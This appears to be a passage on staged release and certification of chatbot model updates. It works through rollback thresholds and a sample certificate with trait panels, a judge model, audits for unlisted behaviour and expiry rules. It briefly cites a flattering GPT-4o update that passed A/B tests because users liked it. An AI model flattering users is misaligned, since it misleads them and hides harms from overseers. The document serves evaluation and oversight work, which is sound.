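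Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million replies a day, and the old model gives harmful advice in 10 of every 100,000 (these figures are invented). The developer sends 1% of the traffic, or 100,000 replies a day, to the new model and will roll it back if 20 or more of a day's replies contain harmful advice. If the rate has not changed, the chance of a false alarm on a given day is about 0.3%. If the rate has tripled, the chance of a rollback on the first day is about 98%, after about 30 harmful replies. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have produced about 3,000. Because the other users still have the old model, the developer can also compare the two models over the same days.

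A staged release helps only if someone measures the right things. OpenAI's A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update looked good because they measured whether users liked the model. The triggers should therefore include user complaints and regular audits for unlisted behaviour, as well as panel scores. Some harms, such as emotional dependence, may take weeks to develop, so each stage has to last long enough for them to appear.

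Conditional approval works only if the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded its weights. Before publishing weights, the developer therefore needs evidence strong enough to justify a release that can't be corrected later. As a compromise, the developer can run the model on its own computers for several months, monitor it, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears.

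### A sample certificate

The following certificate combines a margin certificate with a conditional approval. It covers a hypothetical fine-tune of the chatbot that writes 10 million replies a day. The fine-tuned model runs only on the developer's computers.

| Item | What the certificate states |
|---|---|
| Model | One exact set of weights, with its system prompt, tools and settings |
| Reference | The version in use on 1 January, which stays the same for all later updates |
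| Traits | 50 named traits, with the scoring rules attached |
| Prompts | 5,000 requests drawn at random from last month's logs, each given to both models and scored for all 50 traits |
| Margin | No trait's rate rose by 1 percentage point or more |
| Confidence | If any listed trait had risen by that much, the chance of a pass would have been at most 5% |
| Judge | A language model that caught 90% of known cases in both models' replies |
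| Unlisted behaviour | An open-ended audit of 10,000 replies put the missing mass at 0.12% (95% range 0.02% to 0.22%) |
| Planted shifts | The panel detected 4 of 10 shifts in traits that were not on its list |
| Not covered | Long conversations, requests unlike those in the logs, and behaviour that depends on a hidden cue |
| Monitoring | Daily counts of harmful replies, weekly open-ended audits and a public complaints form |
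| Release | 1% of traffic for two weeks, 10% for two more, then everyone |
| Rollback | 20 or more replies with harmful advice per 100,000, or a serious new behaviour that two reviewers confirm |
| Expiry | After six months, or at any change to the weights, system prompt or tools |

The panel uses 5,000 requests instead of 4,400 because the judge misses 10% of cases. A true rise of one point would be measured as only 0.9 points, so the developer has to use a 0.9-point margin for the measured rates.

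At 10 million replies a day, a missing mass of 0.12% means about 12,000 daily replies with kinds of unwanted behaviour that the audit did not find. Most might be odd verbal habits, or some might be dangerous. A company that uses the chatbot to suggest recipes could reasonably accept that risk, while a crisis helpline probably could not. Customers can judge this only if the certificate includes the missing mass.

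The certificate expires because both the model and its users can change. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, even if the training data look harmless. If a customer fine-tunes the certified model on in-house documents, the result is a different model that needs its own certificate. Even if the weights don't change, past requests will gradually become a poorer guide to what people ask.
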